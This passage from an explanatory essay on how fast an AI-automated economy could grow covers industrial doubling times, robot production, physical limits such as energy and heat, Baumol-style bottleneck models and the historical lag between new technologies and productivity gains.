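Consumption matters much more. In the last row, people consume nearly half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year but one consumed half its surplus, the other would produce about twice as much after two years. A reader of the first post asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that the owners could build more factories, or weapons for an arms race.

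Other readers thought chip production might be the main obstacle, since chip plants are complex and take years to build. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But we can't tell from tables of past purchases whether the few firms that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment could double their output every year.

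### Starting from today's factories

The yearly doubling time applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second post, Binder looks for the fastest way to reach that mix from the present American economy. Binder assumes that robots can do every job from the first day and that a planner decides what to build without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level.

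Output of machinery and metals could double within months because the United States makes so little of them now. Power generation would take the longest of the key industries to double, since it is already large and its plants are expensive. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again by |
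|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Plants running day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Day and night, half-year building delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Day and night, one-year building delay, 30 percent reinvested | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Energy output therefore can't double in the first two years after full automation, even with maximum investment, but it could within about four. Scrapping unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because most buildings are still in use and a house contains little that would help to build a factory.

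The model assumes a planner who makes no mistakes and doesn't wait for permits. It also leaves out the time investors would need to start moving money and builders would need to learn to work with robots. But businesses would probably have automated a good deal before machines could do everything, which would shorten the transition.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables show what existing production methods would allow if robots could do all the work, but not when robots will be able to do it.

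### How fast is robot production growing?

For now, robots that might replace a human worker are rare. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production in 2025 and its recent growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
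| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoid production is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, are growing the slowest.

Demand for robots would rise enormously if they could do most manual work. To see how quickly manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year, doubling about every eight months. But car factories switched to military work to make this possible. Output of a single product can grow very fast when it takes workers and materials from others, but a whole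 economy has to make more of everything it needs.

Gears are the tightest limit on humanoids. Electric motors spin quickly but with little force, so most joints need a precision gearbox, called a reducer, that reduces the speed and increases the force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the number made in 2025. At the present pace of growth, humanoid production would reach that level in two and a half years. But reducers are easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think reducer production could rise ten- to thirtyfold in a few years if demand were high enough.

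If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even 10 million robots working around the clock would do the work of only about 40 million people, or around 1 percent of the world's workforce. These estimates assume that people still run the factories. Robots could speed up production by helping to build more robots, but only after manufacturers had made a large number of them.

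Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, work out when that process would sustain itself. As with the spread of an epidemic, each robot's work must add up to more than one new robot before it wears out. Suppose a robot lasts five years, and its share of the work in mines, chip plants and assembly lines adds up to one new robot every ten years. Without human help, the robot population would shrink. In their baseline, people keep organising production, and the number of humanoids grows from a billion in 2050 to about four billion in 2100, still well below the number of people. The 2050 figure is an assumption based on a bank's forecast.

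### From robot factories to nanotechnology

Davidson and Rose Hadshar's Forethought note divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. They guess that this could double what workers produce, better-run firms could triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs could double it again. They round the total to a tenfold rise, which could happen only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

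Robots replace the workers in the second stage, and growth can then compound. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers use buildings and equipment worth about twice what they produce in a year, so this capital takes about two years to produce its own value. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But its price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and a fast-growing industry has to keep building new factories. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in robot-making then lowers it to about one.

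Both results are close to Binder's, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both teams use the same kind of American capital data. Davidson and Hadshar's appendix also ends with a rougher real-world estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Doublings should then get faster as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They start from the fewer than 100,000 humanoids made so far and continue to 100 trillion, the number that 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could power if each robot used no more energy than a human body. Over this billionfold expansion, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days on their cautious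 assumption and a few hours on their middle one.

This calculation is too optimistic because of its starting point. The one-year doubling time applies to the whole system of factories, mines and power stations behind the robots, which is already too large to grow a billionfold on Earth. In the fourth post, Binder puts the world's energy use at 18 terawatts and estimates that solar panels covering all the land could supply at most 6,000 terawatts. That is 333 times as much, or a little over eight doublings. If the growth rate doubles with every three of these doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to seven or eight weeks by the time panels cover all the land. If the growth rate takes five doublings to double, the doubling time at that point is still nearly four months.

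The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build objects from very small parts. It is called atomically precise manufacturing in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Smaller things are generally faster to build, and Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains. Davidson and Hadshar therefore set their upper limit on speed at robots doubling in "days or weeks".

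Living things show that physics allows fast copying, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to mine ore, refine metal or build power lines. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* mentions one limit on bacteria, the time they need to build ribosomes, the large complexes that make proteins. The fastest algae live on sunlight and double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Engineers don't yet know how to build nanomachines that could do the work of an industrial economy.

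### What would doubling in weeks require?

Binder thinks that without new technology, automated industry could double no faster than every four to eight months. In the third post, he rearranges existing methods to suit an economy where robot labour is cheap and equipment is scarce. Firms no longer need offices or payroll departments. They buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. They also return to some older methods. For example, a 1947 steel mill used far more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel.

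At higher speeds, building time becomes the main obstacle. Suppose that capital produces k times its own value in a year, and that new capital takes τ years to start working. If people reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the growth rate g is given by

g = k × e^(−g × τ)

The last term accounts for waiting, because materials on a building site produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, whereas most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average wait is about half the construction time, or twelve weeks for Tesla.

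A twelve-week wait lowers the last term by only 15 percent if the economy doubles once a year, but by a factor of 64 if it doubles every two weeks, because twelve weeks is then six doublings. To keep doubling every two weeks despite that wait, capital would have to produce its own value in less than eight hours.

Energy imposes a similar limit. A solar panel has to generate as much energy as it took to make before it can power the making of another. For today's large solar farms, this takes about a year. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a system on paper that would need about ten days, including batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Its panels would be a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples, and they would last one year instead of 25. Binder estimates that the system's capacity could double in about 16 days, including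 the factories that make it and the time to build them. Other versions would take 9 to 23 days.

Parts of this design are unproven. The film absorbs light with two layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that manufacturers have not yet used in this way on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts would have to last a year, but tests have run for only hundreds of hours. An economy also needs more than energy. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace but thinks that vehicles, robots and chips might not, because they have longer supply chains.

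An engineer who commented on the third post suggests making machines smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so a tiny machine shop could copy itself in roughly five weeks, though this too is only a calculation.

### How many doublings would fit on Earth?

According to Spodek's *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Nature Physics* that basic physical constraints limit how much the economy can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits often don't work out how much growth those limits would allow.

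Most metals would not run out early. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of American output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Binder expects the copper content to fall to about 0.15 percent in an economy ten times as large. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

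Oil would run short sooner, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If plants ran day and night, switching to nuclear or to solar with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to about a year and a half. The solar estimate is optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was far too little, and Binder agreed.

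If energy use rose in step with output, solar panels would cover all the land after about eight doublings. That would take eight years at one doubling a year, or four months at one every two weeks.

Nuclear power would need much less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar put the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 200,000 terawatts. This is about 11,000 times as much as people use, though Erdil and Besiroglu give a ratio of a thousand. The planet absorbs around 70 percent of this sunlight, or 140,000 terawatts, and radiates the same amount back into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 1 percent more heat requires a temperature about a quarter of a percent higher.

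| Doublings of today's energy use | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming from the heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 terawatts | 0.01% | about 0.01 °C |
| 7 | 2,300 terawatts | 1.6% | about 1 °C |
| 10 | 18,400 terawatts | 13% | 8 to 9 °C |

This simple calculation leaves out effects such as melting ice, which would add to the warming. Solar power would cause less warming than nuclear power, because much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have heated the ground anyway. The economy could also produce more from each unit of energy or move some industry into space. The oceans would delay the warming by decades, but an economy that doubled every two weeks would reach the tenth doubling in twenty weeks, before most of the damage became visible.

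## Why can a few tasks left to people hold back the whole economy?

An industry can copy itself once a year only if robots do every job in it. If people still had to do some of the work, output could double only as fast as they could double the amount of that work they did. As machines make most things cheap, the work left to people becomes the main limit on output, and customers spend a growing share of their money on it. Many economists therefore expect AI to raise growth slowly even if its abilities improve quickly.

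### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol studied why orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. But musicians have to be paid enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so the cost of a performance rises with wages in the rest of the economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it also applies to nursing, teaching and other work in which productivity rises slowly.

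The effect slows growth too. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who either make goods in factories or look after people. Customers want goods and care in equal amounts, and only the factories become more productive.

| Output per factory worker | Factory workers | Care workers | Units of goods, and of care | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
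| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

Each doubling of factory productivity adds less to output than the one before. However productive the factories become, the economy can never produce more than 100 units each of factory goods and care, twice the original amount. If everyone earns the same wage, care's share of spending equals its share of workers, so both rise from 50 to 94 percent.

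Real customers are more flexible than this and buy more goods when goods become cheap. How much the Baumol effect matters for AI depends on how flexible customers are.

### A chain of tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, production requires many tasks. Machines do some and people do the rest, and AI is the latest of many technologies that move tasks from people to machines.

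The key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper, firms use only about 3 percent more of it relative to the others. The price falls by more than the quantity rises, so firms spend less on that task. Whenever σ is below one, tasks are complements, and production needs all of them. If σ is above one, firms spend more on whatever becomes cheap and can eventually do without the rest. The economy in the table is the extreme case where σ is zero.

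Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold, although nearly everything else worked. Research has weak links too. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Most jobs are also chains of tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones pointed out in a May 2026 talk that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. A machine that reads scans well makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects pay to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, such as driving for Uber.

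### What if machines did some tasks for free?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Their model combines the tasks roughly as follows:

Y^(−r) = a₁ × Y₁^(−r) + a₂ × Y₂^(−r) + …, where r = (1 − σ) / σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and each a measures how important a task is. Dividing any term by the whole sum gives that task's share of costs. Because the power is negative, a term shrinks to zero as the amount of its task becomes unlimited. If this happens to tasks with a combined cost share of s, only 1 − s of the sum remains, and output rises by a factor of

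(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent.

Cognitive work is a much larger case. Jones and Tonetti define it as anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and assume it makes up half of all labour. Since labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, s is one third. With σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 19 percent (18 in the paper).

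| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

A 19 percent gain spread over ten years would nearly double American income growth for that decade. Growth would then return to its old rate.

The answer depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely instead on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. The preferred estimate of that elasticity in a review of many such studies is 0.3, while two newer studies give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes labour look easier to replace than any single task is.

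Their own choice of σ has changed. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an earlier draft that used 0.5 and therefore found a gain of 50 percent from unlimited cognitive work. Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19 percent from the article Jones published in summer 2026, but in that article cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

### What do the freed workers do?

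The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, so it leaves out whatever people produce after machines take over their work. In the economy of factories and care, the whole gain came from factory workers who moved into care. With a σ of zero, the formula would give no gain for that economy, even though its output can double.

Suppose instead that all the office workers move to manual tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Manual tasks then get twice as much labour. With σ at 0.3, the result depends on whether the economy also gets more buildings and equipment:

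| After machines take over all cognitive work | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Freed workers stay idle | 19% |
| They move to manual tasks, with the same buildings and equipment | 48% |
| They move, and investment raises buildings and equipment in line with output | 169% |

In the second case, twice as many people share the same tools, and the average wage falls by more than 60 percent. In the third, wages rise as much as output. Benjamin Jones (2026) likewise argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that bottlenecks and changing prices could make automation good for workers. But the third case takes years of building and retraining, and many office workers would not be good at jobs such as electrical work.

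The difference is even larger when people have very little left to do. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks infinitely well and can never do the other 5 percent. By their formula, output rises to 3.6 times its original level. If everyone moved to the remaining tasks, it would rise nearly fiftyfold, which is between five and six doublings. A few human tasks would still limit output, but the limit could be high enough to allow very fast growth before output reached it.

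### Steady automation and steady growth

Aghion and the two Joneses used their model to explain how machines could take over more and more tasks without growth speeding up. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. If investment keeps pace and nothing else improves, output per person grows at a rate of

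growth rate = x / (1 − σ)

In this case, capital's share of income stays stable because two effects offset each other. As machines get better and more plentiful, a smaller share of spending goes to tasks already automated, but each newly automated task adds to capital's share.

For American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that x was about 1.7 percent a year. With a σ of 0.3, growth should have been 1.7 / 0.7 = 2.4 percent, a little above the actual trend of 2 percent. The same equation shows how fast machines would have to take over human work for explosive growth:

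| Growth of output per person | Time for machines to take over half of the remaining human tasks |
|---|---|
| 2.4% a year | 41 years |
| 30% a year | 3.8 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 20 days |

A doubling every two weeks would therefore require firms to automate half of the remaining human work every twenty days and install new equipment at the same pace. Anyone who thinks machines will soon do everything can still expect such growth, since the whole process might take only a few months. But it is hard to reconcile with an economy that has to automate one job at a time.

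### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate when firms automated each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in private business as a whole in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then combined the estimates with official data on output, labour and capital.

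They find that firms gain nothing at the moment they automate a task, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes later, since machines keep improving and people barely do. In American business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved just as much.

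These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti, in their January draft, called the key "weak link". If the true rate was half the estimate, the machines' advantage over people could be as low as 0.1 points a year.

The paper's second half simulates the future. In it, firms spend fixed shares of output on equipment and research, and research produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The figures below come from the 29 March 2026 draft unless another version is named. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026.

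If automation continues as in the past, growth of income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. The January draft put this last figure at 19 percent and Jones's slides from May put it at 15 percent, so the revisions have not changed the general picture. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do everything or can never do the last 3 percent of tasks.

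In the faster simulation, every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers did. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040 (13 percent in the May slides). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The real economy is already behind the faster simulation, which starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent. In the simulation, growth reaches about 5 percent by 2026, more than twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast for the United States. The simulation is therefore better read as showing what would happen over forty years if all machines started improving like computers. Even then, growth takes about twenty years to reach 10 percent.

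The two simulations differ in the strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as follows:

feedback = (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5 percent is an assumption about how fast people improve at their tasks. The 3 percent is the growth rate of total output, which also sets how fast research spending grows. If the feedback is greater than one, growth eventually explodes. The feedback is about one if past patterns continue and about two if all machines improve like computers.

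A small change in σ can therefore determine whether growth in the model explodes. With x at 1.7 percent, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the feedback from just under 1 to 1.3. This is probably why the January draft found feedback strong enough for an explosion even if past patterns continued, while the March draft put it at 0.95. In both drafts the acceleration is slow, so the choice of σ matters much more for the distant future than for 2040.

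### Has computing started to take over?

If computers were about to replace most other inputs, their share of the economy should be rising. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in his 2021 article *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He considered two ways fast progress in computing could speed up growth in the whole economy.

In one scenario, consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods, so the fastest-growing part of the economy becomes the largest. This requires demand to grow by more than prices fall, and Nordhaus found no sign of that. In the other, computers and software replace workers in production. Productivity growth should then speed up, and the share of income going to capital should rise towards 100 percent.

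Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not speeding up. Two were positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. But at the pace he observed, the two shares would have taken about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

Jones and Tonetti offer similar evidence from computing. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became cheaper faster than firms found profitable uses for more of it, as one would expect if σ is below one. Moll and Imas make the same point about the future, arguing that double-digit growth requires, among other things, that people keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated.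 People could instead spend more on goods that still need scarce materials or human contact.

This evidence is limited because the income figures come from statistics published in 2024, before much of the boom in AI data centres. Computing's share also depends on how many tasks computers can do, not only on σ. The share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, when firms were using computers for many new tasks. If AI takes over human work quickly, the share should start to rise again, which would be an early sign that the past is no longer a good guide.

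### Will the weak links last?

Jones himself thinks AI may eventually automate most of the weak links. *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article, includes his view that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all of them. It also notes that Jones went on leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he finished the article.

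In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the paper as a good account of past automation but doubts its forecasts. Little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever holds them back most. For example, if nurses became the main limit on a large industry, a robot that could do their work would be worth an enormous amount.

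Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, but many people now work with AI on the same task. If AI also makes people better at the tasks they keep, the weak links get stronger before anyone automates them.

Coey also objects that numbers fitted to the past forty years or more may change. Coey's examples are the numbers that describe research, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. The same doubt applies to σ, which reflects how firms organised production when machines were good at a narrow set of things. A company designed around AI might avoid some tasks altogether, as online shops do with cashiers' work. But this only makes σ less certain, and it could also turn out to be lower than 0.3. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest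 such changes than to build a model that includes them.

A critic who heard Jones speak makes a simpler objection on the blog Bayesian Investor. The critic argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit growth. Jones and Tonetti list some work that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The critic expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Dementia care might still need people, but building factories doesn't depend on it.

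The critic forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and thinks Jones's model would give a similar result with earlier automation. The critic's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Those tasks mostly involve software, and the critic assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a change.

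The objection is right about human labour but goes too far about σ. Energy, metals and factory space can also be bottlenecks, as the critic agrees, and σ still determines how much a shortage of any of them reduces output. But robots could build more power stations, whereas the number of adult workers can't be increased quickly. How fast the economy could grow would then depend on how fast industry can build more of itself.

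The Bayesian Investor critic attributes nearly all of the dispute with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

The forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 is consistent with Binder's estimates for automated industry, in which energy output could be growing at about that rate five years after robots take over every job. For the forecast to hold on that timeline, robots would have to take over every job by about 2035. That would require many capable robots, and even the highest robot production that Denain and Rivière find plausible for 2030 would replace only a tiny part of the world's workforce.

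## Why have new technologies taken decades to raise growth?

A new machine raises output only after firms have bought it, and often only after they have changed how they work. American factories took about forty years to adopt electric motors and reorganize work around them. Many economists expect AI to follow a similar course, and their argument applies even if machines will eventually be able to do every task.

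### The electric motor

In the late nineteenth century, a typical large factory had one steam engine. It turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, and some engineers already expected electricity to transform factories and homes. But in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give the figures behind these shares for factories:

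| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of the motors' power that came from outside the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's article, links about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

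One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. According to an article from History News Network, many owners replaced the steam engine with a single electric power source but kept the shafts and belts, which barely improved productivity. The larger gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. Owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around the engine. But few owners would tear down a sound building to do this, so the new layout spread mainly as old plants wore out and a building boom in the 1920s replaced them.

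Firms also had to reorganise. Workers who could start and stop their own machines made more decisions, so employers had to train them more and offer contracts that encouraged them to take responsibility. Training takes time partly because people learn much of their work by doing it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes a comparison with cooking, where even a very detailed recipe won't produce a great dish if the cook has no experience.

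Motors depended on other inventions too. In 1899, factories generated more than 60 percent of their motors' electricity themselves, which meant owning a generator and an engine to turn it. Once power companies could deliver cheap electricity over long distances, a small workshop could run motors without owning either. Machine makers also had to design tools with motors built in. AI also depends on other tools, such as software that gives it safe access to a company's records and reliable ways to check its work.

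### Regulation and liability

Rules and labour agreements can delay the use of a technology long after it works. Equipment that could do some or all of the work of London Underground drivers has existed for decades, but the trains still have drivers, who earn close to twice the national median wage, according to The Gradient.

Firms are cautious about using new machines because they may be liable for any harm the machines cause. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in late 2024. The accident didn't stop the technology, as Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. Hospitals face similar risks, and may keep a doctor in charge of every diagnosis even if AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

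The economist Tyler Cowen estimates that 40 to 50 percent of US GDP comes from sectors that will be very slow to adjust, such as government, higher education and health care, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI*. These sectors would slow overall growth, but it could still rise above today's rate. If half the economy did not grow for ten years while the other half doubled its output, total output at today's prices would rise by 50 percent, or about 4 percent a year.

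### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Large businesses had used computers since the 1950s, and the first microprocessors had gone on sale in 1971. Yet American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, roughly half the rate of the 25 years before that. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric generators.

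Events soon seemed to prove David right. From about 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* attributes this partly to the internet, which companies could use to reorganise their supply chains and find customers and workers more easily.

Growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent. The faster decade left output per hour only about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. This supports the idea that gains from a new technology arrive late, but also suggests the faster growth may not last. When a firm reorganises, it produces more afterwards, but its output grows faster only while the change is under way. Over the long run, US income growth stayed near 2 percent through both electrification and computing.

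### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official statistics exaggerate these delays and, later, the recovery. They study general-purpose technologies, which people use and improve across most of the economy. When a firm adopts one, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, retraining and reorganising data. This work is an investment, since it will raise output for years, but national accounts miss much of it, so the staff appear to have produced nothing.

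Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For three years, five of them work on reorganising the firm. Each year of reorganising adds two units to annual output from the next year on.

| Year | Units the firm makes | Reorganisation work, valued at cost | Measured growth of productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | −5% |
| 2 | 97 | 5 | 2% |
| 3 | 99 | 5 | 2% |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 7% |

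If statisticians counted the reorganisation as output, productivity growth would be zero in the first year and about 2 percent in each of the other three. The error comes from changes in the hidden investment:

measured growth ≈ true growth − (rise in hidden investment / output)

Hidden investment rises by five units in the first year, so measured growth is five points too low. In the fourth year the staff go back to their old jobs, so hidden investment falls by five units and measured growth is five points too high. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

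Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16 percent higher than the official figure if the hidden investment in computer hardware and software had been counted. Even if the whole gap had opened up in twenty years, the official figures would have understated annual productivity growth by only about 0.7 percentage points, which could hide a useful improvement in growth but not an explosion.

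An early fall in productivity doesn't show that a firm is on a J-curve and will see a rise later, because productivity also falls when a firm wastes its money. Evidence from firms that have already benefited is more useful. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that some firms have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI before they knew how to use it. Most firms haven't adopted it on a large scale, but perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and have become much more productive.

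### Is AI raising productivity yet?

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, Dow Jones Newswires reports in *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* (2026). The third-quarter figure was revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. The productivity figure dates from before this revision, so it will probably rise too.

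Data revisions have already changed the debate about AI. In early 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the country was starting to benefit from its investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth at 2.3 percent in 2025 and 3.2 percent in 2024, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). By these figures, productivity growth slowed in 2025 as more people started using AI.

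The timing of the longer pickup is another reason to doubt that AI caused most of it. Four Federal Reserve economists find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving technology.

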